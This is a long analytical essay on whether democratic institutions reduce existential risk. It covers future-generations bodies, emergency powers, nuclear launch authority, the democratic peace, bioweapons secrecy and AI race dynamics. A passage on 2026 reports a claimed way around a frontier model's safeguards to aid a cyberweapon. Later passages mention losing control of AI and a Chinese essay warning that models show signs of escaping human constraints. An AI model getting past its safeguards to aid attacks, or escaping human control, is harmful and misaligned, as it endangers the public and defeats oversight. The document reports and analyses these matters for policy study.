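John and MacAskill propose several ways of making governments look further ahead. The most modest is a government research office that can choose its own subjects. The US Congress had a similar office, the Office of Technology Assessment, which produced 750 studies between 1972 and 1995. Congress abolished it even though 91% of congressional staff in a 1990 survey rated its reports useful or very useful, and one analysis credited its work on synthetic fuels with helping to save about $60 billion.

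They would also require a statement of long-term effects for any law that matters beyond the next few years, just as many countries already require statements of environmental effects. A bill in Britain's House of Lords would have made public bodies assess effects at least 25 years ahead, but it did not become law. Another proposal is a permanent assembly of randomly chosen citizens to advise the government on behalf of future people.

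Four countries have tried giving future generations an official representative, with different results. In 2001 Israel's parliament created a Commission for Future Generations under a retired judge, who could demand information from ministries and delay bills while preparing an opinion on them. When the judge's term ended in 2006, parliament did not appoint a successor. Hungary's parliament elected a commissioner in 2008 with powers to investigate complaints and challenge projects that threatened the environment. In 2012 the government made the commissioner a deputy to the general ombudsman, with weaker powers.

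Two gentler institutions have lasted. Finland's parliament set up a Committee for the Future in 1993 and made it permanent in 2000. Its members are ordinary legislators who respond to a report on the future that the government writes each term. Wales passed a law in 2015 that requires public bodies to consider future generations, and created a commissioner to advise them. The first commissioner, Sophie Howe, opposed a planned motorway near Newport, and the Welsh government dropped it in 2019. But the first minister cited the motorway's cost and environmental damage, so it's hard to say how much difference Howe made.

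John and MacAskill conclude from Hungary and Israel that bodies with strong powers are still too partisan to survive a change of government. Four cases is a small sample, and Hungary's may have another explanation. Its ruling party was rewriting the constitution and weakening other checks on its power, so it may have removed the commissioner because it disliked restraint of any kind.

John and MacAskill suggest a much stronger reform for the coming decades or centuries, an upper house of parliament devoted entirely to future generations. Its members would be chosen largely by lot, and no bill could pass without its consent. Decades later, the government would set their pensions according to how well their decisions had turned out.

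This might work for forests or public debt, where results become clear within a few decades, but it would work badly for rare catastrophes. If careless members left a 1% chance of disaster and careful ones reduced it to 0.5%, members would still collect their full pensions in 99% of careless houses and 99.5% of careful ones. Someone would have to judge the members by the quality of their precautions instead, which requires much the same expertise as choosing the precautions.

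## Speed of decision and emergency powers

Even a democracy that takes distant dangers seriously may act too late, because debate, votes and court review may take too long in some emergencies. The political scientist David Runciman concludes that "democracy cannot control existential risk", according to a review of his book *How Democracy Ends*. He quotes Bostrom's warning that democracies will struggle to act decisively until they have seen what is at stake, even though the first demonstration might leave no chance to act.

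### Noticing, agreeing and acting

A government can be slow to notice a danger, agree on a response, or carry it out. Votes and court reviews mainly delay agreement. Suppose a government takes 30 days to notice a new pathogen, 10 days to agree what to do and 20 days to distribute masks. Abolishing all debate would cut the total from 60 days to 50, while noticing the pathogen twice as fast would cut it to 45.

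Runciman mostly argues that democracies can be slow to notice dangers. He thinks climate change is too diffuse for people to feel its effects clearly, and that mass campaigning against nuclear weapons faded after the Cold War although the weapons remained. But a dictator may notice a danger even later, because subordinates hide bad news, as they did before and after Chernobyl. Runciman doesn't recommend authoritarian rule. He accepts that it can be quick, but fears that rulers who justify everything by urgency soon become impossible to challenge. He also values democracy's changes of direction because they help prevent lock-in.

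Democracies can agree quickly once a danger is obvious. The US Congress passed the Patriot Act, which expanded surveillance and detention powers, 45 days after the attacks of September 11, 2001. In 2008 it approved $700 billion to rescue the financial system about two weeks after the government asked for it. Congress didn't pass the main law meant to prevent another such crisis until July 2010.

New technology is harder to legislate for. *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila et al., 2025) describes a "pacing problem", in which laws take years to pass while the technology keeps changing. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and it came into force in August 2024. ChatGPT was released in between, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models. The paper also discusses the Collingridge dilemma, in which people can't easily foresee a technology's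 harms until it is widely used, and by then it is hard to control. Quicker decisions would help with the pacing problem, but even a ruler with the power to ban a technology overnight would need to know which ones to ban. The 29 European experts surveyed for the paper broadly agreed that enforcement would matter more than the scope or technical details of the rules, so passing the rules sooner might not have helped much.

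### Who can order a nuclear launch

The best argument for letting one person decide comes from nuclear war. A missile launched from Russia would take about half an hour to reach the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast could take about 15 minutes or less. Officers need some of that time to detect the missiles and check the warning. A president who wanted to launch America's land-based missiles before the attack destroyed them might have less than ten minutes to decide, which is too little time for Congress to meet. The president can therefore order a launch alone. Advisers may object but cannot veto it. Lower down the chain of command, however, at least two officers must act together to launch a missile.

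The US president's sole authority to order a nuclear strike began as a way to keep the decision away from the generals. In August 1945, after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, President Truman told the military to drop no more atomic bombs without his approval. Bombers took hours to reach their targets, so speed was not the reason for his order. Long-range missiles arrived more than a decade later and made speed a new reason for presidents to keep this power to themselves.

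The literary scholar Elaine Scarry calls the result a "thermonuclear monarchy". As Cremer and Kemp summarise her argument, it violates constitutional rights, the deliberative nature of democracy and any social contract. They also quote Richard Nixon's boast that he could pick up a telephone "and in twenty-five minutes seventy million people will be dead". Scarry contrasts this with conventional war, in which Congress is supposed to vote first and large numbers of soldiers must then be willing to fight. Presidents have often gone to war without a declaration from Congress, so the first check is weaker in practice than in law. Soldiers can still refuse to fight a conventional war, but a nuclear war needs very few of them.

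The argument from speed applies only when enemy missiles are already on their way, because a president who wants to strike first faces no deadline. Even under attack, the United States would lose some missiles by waiting but could still retaliate days later from submarines hidden at sea.

Waiting also gives officers time to discover that an alarm is false. If convincing false alarms happened once in 20 years and real surprise attacks once in 1,000 years, only about 2% of convincing alarms would be real. In November 1979, American warning computers showed a massive Soviet attack because a training scenario had entered the live system, and officers needed several minutes to establish that there were no missiles.

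Requiring more people to agree would make a mistaken launch less likely. Suppose each person would order a launch in 10% of false alarms and 90% of real attacks. If three people judge independently and all have to agree, they will launch in 0.1% of false alarms and 73% of real attacks. Supporters of sole authority worry that an enemy might be more tempted to attack if it doubted that the United States would respond. But three people who decided against launching could reconsider the next day, as long as they and the submarines survived. A more serious problem is that three people looking at the same screen would not judge independently, so the benefit would be smaller than in this example.

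Shared authority may have prevented a nuclear attack in October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis. American ships were dropping signalling charges around a Soviet submarine that carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts its captain was ready to fire, but Vasili Arkhipov, a senior officer who happened to be aboard, refused to agree. Historians dispute the details.

Most American proposals for shared authority concern the first use of nuclear weapons. A bill that Senator Edward Markey and Representative Ted Lieu introduced in 2016 would forbid a nuclear first strike unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorised the strike. Critics object that a public vote would warn the enemy. In 2018 the scholars Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman suggested having the defence secretary certify that a launch order was genuine and the attorney general certify that it was legal. This could take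 only minutes, but the president appoints both officials and can dismiss them.

The political scientist Robert Dahl asked in a 1985 book whether citizens should leave decisions about nuclear weapons to "guardians", a small group who rule because they know more. Dahl accepted that most people lack the technical knowledge. But he argued that guardians would also have to make moral judgments, such as whether it is right to threaten millions of civilians to deter an attack, and knowing how missiles work doesn't make anyone an expert on morality. He also distinguished delegating a decision, which lets citizens take it back, from giving up control of it. Nobody can take back a launch, but citizens can decide years in advance whether to permit a first strike and who must approve it. They might not choose restraint, since many people tell pollsters they would support using nuclear weapons in some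 circumstances.

### The "Stomp Reflex"

Cremer and Kemp use the term "Stomp Reflex" for governments' tendency to use emergencies to reassert their authority and hide it from scrutiny. In their account, a threat frightens people into accepting exceptional powers, and the temporary measures then become permanent and spread into ordinary law. Because greater fear can justify stronger powers, Cremer and Kemp worry about governments invoking the risk of extinction.

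They trace much of today's American surveillance to the Patriot Act and argue that the routine use of emergency powers helped destroy the Weimar Republic. They also think nuclear secrecy weakened democratic control of the military while doing little to stop the weapons from spreading. They add that emergency powers are based on the assumption that the public will panic, but that disaster research shows mass panic is a myth and panic among elites is a real danger.

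These cases show that the Stomp Reflex exists, but not how common it is. At least 137 countries declared a state of emergency between 1985 and 2014, according to *This time is different?*, and most did not become dictatorships as a result. *Unconstitutional States of Emergency* (Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali) examined 853 declarations and classed 115 (about 13%) as unlawful. Autocracies were more likely than democracies to break their own constitutions, and political turmoil led to unlawful emergencies more often than natural disasters did.

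The first of these patterns reversed during the pandemic. In *Covid and the Constitution*, Bjørnskov and Voigt (2026) found that unlawful emergencies were substantially more likely in democracies. Unlawful behaviour was also more likely where constitutions gave governments more permissive emergency powers, which doesn't fit well with the explanation that democracies have stricter laws to break. A lawful emergency can still do great harm if the constitution allows almost anything.

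### Do emergency powers save lives?

Cremer and Kemp cite a study of natural disasters that, they say, found more deaths where executives used more emergency provisions. The description fits *Emergencies*, by the economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt, except that Bjørnskov and Voigt measured the powers written into constitutions, not those governments used.

Their data cover 122 countries from 1990 to 2011, but only in years when a natural disaster affected at least one in a thousand inhabitants. They scored each constitution from 0 to 1 on how easily the government could declare an emergency. A second score measured what the government gained by doing so, such as powers to dissolve parliament, suspend rights, seize property or censor the press. They then compared disaster deaths, after adjusting for the number of people affected, population, income and type of government.

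Countries with the strongest emergency powers had roughly 2.2 times as many deaths as those with the weakest, with a margin of error from about 1.3 to 4 times. The power to suspend rights mattered most. How easily a government could declare an emergency made no clear difference on average.

Whether the government declared an emergency also made no significant difference. If misuse of these powers were killing people, the extra deaths should appear mainly after a declaration, and the estimates are too imprecise to rule out that pattern. But an earthquake kills most of its victims before a government can declare an emergency, so the powers would have to cause deaths in some other way, perhaps by weakening preparation.

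The comparison is mostly between different countries, so other differences between them could explain the correlation. In an earlier paper, Bjørnskov and Voigt found that emergency powers tend to be stronger in countries with recent coups and weaker in countries prone to natural disasters. Countries with recent coups may be badly governed in other ways, and the earthquake studies suggest that disaster-prone countries are better prepared. Either could produce the same correlation even if emergency powers had no effect. *Emergencies* reports almost no link between exposure to disasters and the strength of emergency powers, which is reassuring but hard to reconcile with the earlier result.

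The study doesn't support the idea that strong emergency powers save lives, and it is weak evidence that they increase deaths. It also doesn't show that a single elected executive is dangerous. Outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, presidential democracies had about 40% fewer deaths than parliamentary ones. For existential risk, the greater danger may come after the emergency. Bjørnskov and Voigt cite research by Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney showing that states of emergency are often the start of democratic decline.

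### Frontier AI in 2026

The US government made several unusually fast decisions about AI in 2026. On June 2 President Trump signed an executive order on AI. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) explains that, under the order, a group led by the National Security Agency would design a framework for giving the government access to new models up to thirty days before release. The order called this framework voluntary and said that nothing in it authorised mandatory licensing.

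Ten days later, the Commerce Department ordered the AI company Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company had about 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane. It couldn't check its users' nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone.

The two sides disagreed about the danger. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could make a cyberweapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the method had revealed only a few minor, already known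 vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. It added that the order gave no details of the government's concern. The government withdrew the controls on June 30, after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate on future releases. Fable 5 became available again worldwide the next day. A small group of American cybersecurity firms had regained access to Mythos 5 the week before, according to the German broadcaster DW.

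The action also affected other companies. On June 26 OpenAI limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's request, and waited until July for approval to release it more widely. Adam Conner argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress) that companies could no longer treat such requests as voluntary after seeing what had happened to Anthropic.

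The government finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. Allen (2026) reports in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that Protect Democracy, a pressure group, sued for information about it. The framework was still secret in mid-October, according to Conner (2026) in *The Many Open Questions*.

On December 3, officials and six companies agreed on deadlines for a separate accord on AI safety. The companies are to hire outside auditors by December 31, and control standards and board reviews are due in January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (Political Wire, 2026) quotes a description of the accord as "nonbinding".

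Britain moved more slowly. In the July 2024 King's Speech, which sets out planned laws, the government said it intended to legislate on the most powerful AI models, but it had not passed such a law by December 2026.

| Decision | Speed | What the public could see |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order, June 2 | About two months after Anthropic announced Mythos | The full text |
| Order to Anthropic, June 12 | About 90 minutes to comply | Both sides' accounts, but at first no official legal basis |
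| Controls withdrawn, June 30 | 18 days later | An outline of Anthropic's commitments, without the detailed terms |
| Framework for new models, August | About two months after the executive order | Not the framework itself |
| Audit deadlines, December 3 | Four weeks to hire auditors | The deadlines |
| British law on powerful models | Announced in July 2024, not passed by December 2026 | The government's stated intention |

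The order to Anthropic was the fastest decision and one of the least open, but the secrecy did little to make it faster. Officials could have sent the same letter at 5:21 and published its legal basis that evening. They had a good reason to withhold the details of the jailbreak for a while, since attackers might have used them, but they could have shown them to a judge in private. Taking longer doesn't guarantee openness, since officials spent about two months on the framework for new models and then kept it secret.

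The episode also shows that a democracy can act on AI within hours when its legislature has already given officials the power. Congress passed the export-control law in 2018, but may not have meant it to cover this case. Rozenshtein notes that export controls had not traditionally applied to foreigners using American software over the internet, and the House had passed a bill in January to extend them.

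An unnecessary halt is much easier to reverse than a missile launch. That is a reason to let a few people halt a dangerous activity quickly, but require many to agree before anyone starts something irreversible. However, officials can also abuse the power to halt. Conner imagines a president who blocks one company's model but approves a model from a rival in which his family has invested. The Pentagon was already in a legal dispute with Anthropic, and without a public standard, outsiders could not easily tell whether a restriction on the company was a precaution or a punishment.

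### Agreeing on the rules beforehand

A legislature can reach most of the necessary agreement before a crisis begins. It can decide which dangers justify which powers, let an agency use those powers quickly, make them expire after a fixed time, and have courts review what the agency did. Conner proposes a similar temporary power to restrict AI models, with mandatory disclosure, court review and a possible override by Congress. Anthropic also accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, provided a law sets out a fair and transparent process.

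Central banks already combine fast decisions with some democratic control. The British government sets an inflation target, and since 1998 a committee at the Bank of England has had the legal power to set interest rates to meet it. The committee publishes its votes, and the governor has to explain large misses in a public letter. In March 2020 the committee cut rates twice within ten days, outside its normal schedule, so fast decisions don't have to be left to one person. The Treasury can give the Bank orders in an extreme economic emergency, but those orders lapse after 28 days unless both Houses of Parliament approve them, and after three months even with approval.

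Expiry dates don't always keep emergency powers temporary. Congress wrote them into 16 parts of the Patriot Act, then made 14 of those parts permanent in 2006. The legal scholar Bruce Ackerman has suggested requiring a larger majority for each renewal of emergency powers, rising to 80%, so that a small minority could eventually end them, though that minority could also end powers that were still necessary.

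Rules written in advance can also be too permissive. According to *Contracting for Catastrophe*, the share of countries with emergency provisions in their constitutions rose from about 70% at the end of the Second World War to about 90% by 2000, and constitutions have come to list more reasons for using them.

Central banks are also an easier case than existential risk. They get new inflation figures every month and can raise a rate they cut too far, while an agency responsible for preventing extinction might not learn that its standards were too lax until it was too late. Someone would also have to decide how much risk is acceptable, which is a question about values as well as facts, as Dahl argued. Nuclear regulators do set numerical limits. The American guideline is less than one case of severe core damage in 10,000 years of a reactor's operation. Engineers can check a reactor design against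 that figure using records of how often pumps and valves fail, but they have no comparable records for an AI system more capable than any before it.

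## War, nuclear weapons and arms races

Democracies rarely fight each other. Scholars call this the democratic peace, and it is one of the best-supported findings about war. If it also holds between nuclear-armed states, the spread of democracy would make some nuclear wars very unlikely.

### Why democracies rarely fight each other

One explanation for peace between democracies is that politicians who settle disputes at home by bargaining and voting expect other democracies to do the same. Another is that democratic leaders need many people's consent to go to war. Their preparations are slow and public, which gives both sides time to negotiate, and their threats are more believable because voters may punish a leader who backs down. According to selectorate theory, a leader who needs a large coalition to stay in power can't make up for a lost war by handing out private favours. Such a leader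 will avoid wars that look hard to win and spend heavily on any war that starts. This makes democracies unattractive targets for each other, while weak autocracies are much more attractive.

Experiments suggest that voters' attitudes contribute to peace between democracies. In a design first used in the United States and Britain, researchers describe a country that is building nuclear weapons, tell only some respondents that it is a democracy, and ask everyone whether they would support attacking it. *The Generalizability of IR Experiments* repeated the experiment in several countries. In Brazil and Germany, with about 3,000 respondents each, people were less willing to attack a democracy. Respondents may have assumed that a democracy would be friendlier or more like their own country, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of elections.

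The main statistical worry is that something else causes both democracy and peace. In *Robustness of Empirical Evidence for the Democratic Peace*, Imai and Lo (2021) calculate that a hidden cause would have to be 47 times as common among pairs of democracies as among other pairs of countries to explain away the correlation. Jerome Cornfield and colleagues used the same kind of argument in 1959 to answer some statisticians who had suggested that a gene might make people both smoke and develop lung cancer. Smokers had about nine times as much lung cancer as non-smokers, so the gene would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers. By this measure, the link between democracy and peace is at least five times as robust as the link between smoking and lung cancer.

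Trade, modern market economies, or the Cold War alliance of most democracies against the Soviet Union might instead explain the peace between democracies. Imai and Lo conclude that none of the confounders proposed so far is strong enough to explain the correlation between democracy and peace. But trade could still be part of how democracy produces peace, if democracies trade more because they are democracies. A strong correlation also doesn't resolve Porter and Gibbons's doubt about whether it is elections or other liberal institutions that keep the peace.

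The test also doesn't show which way the causation runs. Peace may make democracy easier, because a country with settled borders has less need for a large army or an all-powerful executive. The historical record is also shorter than it looks, because there were few democracies before 1914. The economist Henry Farber and the political scientist Joanne Gowa found in 1995 that those few were not clearly less likely to fight each other than other countries were.

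### Wars that the democratic peace doesn't cover

Most studies find that democracies go to war about as often as other countries, but not with each other. The democratic peace therefore applies to only some possible nuclear wars. Nine states have nuclear weapons, which makes 36 pairs. If we count the United States, Britain, France, India and Israel as democracies, only ten of those pairs are between democracies. The other 26 include the United States and Russia, the United States and China, and India and Pakistan, where a nuclear war seems much more likely than between Britain and France.

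If Russia became a stable democracy, there would be five more pairs of nuclear-armed democracies, including Russia and the United States, which have by far the largest arsenals. But the transition could be dangerous. Edward Mansfield and Jack Snyder have argued that countries partway to democracy are more likely to start wars when their institutions are weak, because politicians compete for votes by stirring up nationalism. Other researchers dispute the finding, which depends on a small number of wars.

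India and Pakistan came close to being an exception to the democratic peace. In 1999, a year after both countries tested nuclear weapons, Pakistani troops crossed into the Kargil district of Indian-held Kashmir, and the fighting killed around a thousand people or more. Both countries had elected governments. But Pakistan's army planned the operation, and accounts differ on how much the prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, knew about it. A few months later the army overthrew him. Defenders of the democratic peace can reasonably say that Pakistan's elected politicians did not control the decision. If so, elections alone are not enough to keep the peace.

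Democracies can also start wars with autocracies over nuclear weapons. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026, after years of dispute about its nuclear programme. The democratic peace concerns wars between democracies, so it gives no reason to expect the two countries to have refrained from attacking.

### Personalist dictators and the bomb

Most early studies found that democracies and autocracies were about equally likely to seek nuclear weapons. *Making It Personal* (Way and Weeks, 2014) argues that these studies missed an important difference because they treated all autocracies alike. In a personalist dictatorship, one person dominates the state, and neither the army nor the ruling party has much independent power. In other autocracies, senior officers or party officials can restrain the leader or remove him, as Soviet officials removed Khrushchev in 1964.

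Personalist dictators have an unusual reason to want nuclear weapons. They fear foreign intervention, but an army capable of resisting it might overthrow them. Saddam Hussein was so afraid of a coup that he restricted communication between his senior officers, which made it almost impossible for them to plan or train together. A nuclear programme puts military power in the hands of scientists, who are much less able to seize the capital. These dictators also face less opposition to the cost. North Korea spent large sums on its programme in the 1990s while many of its people starved.

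Way and Weeks measured personalism with questions such as whether the leader personally controlled the security forces and whether the party's top committee merely approved his decisions. By this measure Stalin and Mao were personalist dictators, but Khrushchev was not. In a draft of the paper, Way and Weeks (2012) compared regimes from 1946 to 2009 using two lists of nuclear programmes. On one list, personalist regimes were pursuing nuclear weapons in 7% of the years they were in power, and all other regimes in 2.1%. On the other, the figures were 5.4% and 2.7%.

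These percentages give a lot of weight to slow programmes. Libya, for example, spent more than thirty years seeking a bomb and never built one. Way and Weeks therefore also analysed the starts of programmes separately. In their simplest model, a personalist regime was about 2.5 times as likely as other regimes to start one in a given year. But there were only 15 or 17 starts, depending on the list, so the estimate is imprecise, and some versions of it are not statistically significant by the usual standard.

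The study is good evidence against leaving such decisions to one unchecked person. It is much weaker evidence for elections, because a party committee or a group of generals may provide enough restraint. Voters may even favor nuclear weapons, which have been popular in India, Pakistan and France. The political scientist Matthew Kroenig found that democracies were more likely to acquire them.

For existential risk, the size of an arsenal matters more than the number of countries that want one. Way and Weeks drop countries from their data once they have a weapon, so their findings don't cover how large arsenals become. The American stockpile peaked at about 31,000 warheads in the 1960s, under elected presidents. The Soviet stockpile grew even larger by the 1980s, long after Stalin's death, under leaders who depended on their party colleagues. Personalist dictators have contributed to the spread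 of nuclear weapons, but most of the danger of a civilisation-ending nuclear war came from the United States and the Soviet Union, neither of which was a personalist dictatorship when its arsenal peaked.

### Two secret biological weapons programmes

The United States and the Soviet Union both developed biological weapons in secret. The American programme began during the Second World War. In 1950 the navy sprayed bacteria it believed harmless over San Francisco to study how an attack would spread, and the public did not learn of this until 1976. So a democracy hid dangerous research, and even an experiment on its own citizens, for decades.

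But the American biological weapons programme was easier to stop. In March 1968 thousands of sheep died near an army test site in Utah after a trial of nerve gas, a chemical weapon. Journalists and members of Congress began asking what else the army was doing, and in November 1969 President Nixon ended the development of biological weapons for attack. He did so partly because of public pressure, and partly because his advisers thought these weapons added little to a nuclear arsenal and that poorer countries might copy them.

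The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning biological weapons in 1972 and then secretly expanded its programme. It set up Biopreparat, which looked like a civilian pharmaceutical business and employed tens of thousands of people. Its scientists worked on weaponising smallpox and on antibiotic-resistant strains of plague and anthrax. Western governments learned the size of the programme only when one of Biopreparat's directors, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. The anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk in 1979 could have exposed the wider programme, but Soviet officials concealed the cause.

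The CIA also broke the rules by keeping a small stock of shellfish toxin after Nixon had ordered its destruction, and a Senate committee exposed this in 1975. No elected committee in the Soviet Union could have investigated Biopreparat, and no newspaper there could have published such a committee's findings.

This comparison covers only two countries, and they differed in many other ways. Soviet leaders may also have believed that the Americans were cheating. Still, the comparison is more relevant to existential risk than most evidence about democracy, because an engineered pathogen could spread worldwide. It also limits what we can infer from Way and Weeks, because the Soviet Union of the 1970s had a strong ruling party rather than a personalist dictator, yet it ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. Checks within a ruling group may not help if everyone in the group wants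 the weapon and outsiders can't find out about it.

### Would voters refuse to use nuclear weapons?

Cremer and Kemp argue that democratic procedures restrain extreme measures, which suggests that the public is more cautious than its government. Surveys about nuclear weapons are a demanding test of this idea.

In 1945, 85% of Americans approved of the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but by 2015 only 46% thought it had been right. In ordinary polls, however, people do not have to choose between the lives of foreign civilians and those of their own soldiers. Sagan and Valentino (2017) tested that choice in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*. They showed a representative sample of Americans a fictional news story in which Iran attacks an American warship and Congress declares war. The president can either send troops to Tehran and lose many American lives, or drop a nuclear bomb on an Iranian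 city to try to end the war (Stanford News, *Public opinion unlikely to curb a U.S. president's use of nuclear weapons*, 2017).

When the invasion would kill 20,000 American soldiers and the bomb 100,000 Iranian civilians, 56% preferred the bomb, according to Sagan and Valentino's own summary in *Does the Noncombatant Immunity Norm Have Stopping Power?* Another group read about a conventional air attack that would kill the same number of civilians, and 67% preferred that to the invasion. The difference suggests that some people do object to nuclear weapons in particular, though not enough to form a majority. In a version with two million Iranian deaths, 60% said they would approve of the nuclear strike. (Someone can approve of a president's decision without preferring it, so we can't compare the 60% directly with the 56%.)

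Women supported the nuclear strike at least as much as men did. Cremer and Kemp cite evidence that giving women the vote has made violent conflict less likely, but that effect evidently does not always extend to a war already under way. Most supporters of the strike also said that Iranians were partly to blame for not overthrowing their government, even though Iranians live under a dictatorship.

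The scenario may overstate support for bombing, because it forces people to choose between two terrible options and implies that bombing might work. Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery repeated part of the experiment and found that most Americans thought it wrong to target civilians, and that asking about law and ethics could change their answers. Sagan and Valentino think their test understates support, because a survey can't reproduce the fear and anger of a real war. We don't know which of these effects is larger.

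Americans are not unusual in their willingness to support nuclear strikes. In *Kettles of Hawks* (2022), Dill, Sagan and Valentino ran an experiment in the United States, Britain, France and Israel. In every country, a majority or close to it supported a nuclear strike if it worked better than conventional weapons, but support fell as civilian deaths rose. Israelis were the most willing to use nuclear weapons, the French and Americans were about equal, and the British were the least willing. Data from the political scientist Lauren Sukin also suggest that few people hold absolute views for or against nuclear weapons.

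Polls on the real war with Iran give some support to Cremer and Kemp's argument. Days before the war began, 49% of Americans opposed an attack and 27% supported one (YouGov, 2026). In April, YouGov found 53% against the war and 34% for it. By July, 52% of respondents to the University of Maryland's *Poll on Iran War July 2026* wanted the United States to end the war at once, while 24% wanted more military action whenever the White House thought it necessary. In March, only 27% trusted President Trump to make the right decisions about using nuclear weapons, according to AP-NORC's *Most say the United States' recent military actions against Iran have gone too far*.

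In the fictional war, Iran attacked first and thousands of American soldiers were about to die, whereas in the real war of 2026 the United States chose to attack. People seem to be more cautious than their government about starting a war, but much less cautious about escalating one to save their own troops. If so, a public vote would be most useful before a war begins and would be a poor safeguard during one, even if there were time to hold it.

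The public's caution didn't prevent the war in 2026 either. Opposition in a poll restrains a government only if the government expects to lose something it cares about by ignoring it. A majority of Republicans, the president's own party, supported the attack beforehand, and no general election was due for more than eight months.

### The argument for winning the AI race

Some people think the best way to prevent a permanent tyranny is for democracies to build the most advanced AI first. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that a lead of even a year or two could bring a decisive military advantage. An autocracy that built it first might use AI to crush opposition at home and dominate other countries. Aschenbrenner also thinks a comfortable lead would make AI safer, because the leading country could slow down at the most dangerous stage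 without being overtaken.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that a coalition of democracies should secure its supply of chips, build quickly, and limit its adversaries' access to chips and the machines that make them. The coalition would use its lead to gain military superiority, and share the benefits of AI with countries that joined. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, also want to spread data centres and the main parts of the chip industry across democratic countries. But they want many groups within and between countries to have access to frontier AI, because whoever controls a much more capable system could seize power anywhere.

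This argument depends on an early lead lasting. Goldstein and Salib doubt that early advantages usually last, at least in markets, and note that neither Standard Oil nor U.S. Steel dominates the world today. A military lead could be different, because the leader can use force to stop others from catching up. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949 and did not use force this way, though it had few bombs for most of that time. Aschenbrenner would reply that advanced AI could speed up every other kind of research, so its owner's lead might keep growing.

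Even if a lead does last, racing for it adds danger, because hurried developers are more likely to lose control of their AI. Suppose racing raises the democracies' chance of winning from 60% to 80%, and a permanent tyranny is 15 percentage points more likely if an autocracy wins. Racing then lowers the risk of tyranny by about 3 percentage points (0.2 × 0.15), so it lowers total existential risk only if it raises the chance of losing control by less than that. If tyranny is 50 points more likely after an autocratic victory, the threshold rises to about 10 points. Nobody knows any of these numbers, and people who agree about the danger of autocracy can still disagree about racing if they estimate the danger of haste differently.

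### Racing as the danger

If the autocracy speeds up in response, the democracies' chance of winning may return to 60%, and each side will have accepted more danger without improving its odds. Bostrom, Shulman and Stuart Armstrong model such a race in *Racing to the Precipice*. In their model, each team can gain speed by neglecting safety, and the winner may then cause a disaster. Teams take more risk when they dislike the idea of a rival winning. They can also take more risk when they know how capable the others are, because a team that knows it is slightly behind has a reason to neglect safety.

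Racing also leaves less time to think. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the last century's technological progress happening ten times as fast, so that the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours instead of 13 days. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, thought a decision within 24 hours would have been far riskier.

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, shows that an arms race can continue after the original reason for it is gone. Many of its scientists joined because they feared that Nazi Germany would get the bomb first. By the end of 1944, Allied investigators had found that Germany was nowhere near building one. Joseph Rotblat left the project, but almost everyone else stayed. Hardly anyone in Congress knew the project's purpose, and Harry Truman learned the full details only after becoming president in April 1945. The secrecy protected the work from German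 and Japanese spies, though not from Soviet ones, and it prevented any public debate about whether to continue.

Elections can also encourage an arms race. In 1960 John F. Kennedy campaigned on a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. Satellite photographs soon showed that the Soviet Union had only a handful of long-range missiles and that the United States was well ahead, but Kennedy's government still built hundreds more missiles. Officials had kept much of the intelligence secret, so voters couldn't easily check the claim.

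Aschenbrenner wants AI companies to guard their work much more closely so that China can't steal it. This is a reasonable precaution if theft would erase the democracies' lead, but the secrecy could also hide near-misses from legislators and voters. A government could protect a model's design and still publish its safety failures, though officials in a race will be tempted to hide both.

The American public doesn't seem to want faster AI development. In July 2026, YouGov found that 63% of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly. The poll did not cover whether they would still want to slow down if China might then take the lead. Sagan and Valentino's experiment suggests that answers could change a lot when people must weigh a general principle against a threat to their own country.

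### China and the United States in 2026

The case for racing is strongest if the rival doesn't care about safety. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay that makes this harder to believe of China. The essay, *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted in the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (November 2026), called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in a Chinese outlet this authoritative.

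China also plans to speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for every stage of an AI system's life, its economic planning agency said on November 3 (ifeng, *China fits AI with a "safety valve"*, November 2026). The standards' effect will depend on what they require and whether the government enforces them against companies it wants to succeed.

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen the same month. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI under human control, as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America (November 2026), no written statement from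 the talks included that agreement.

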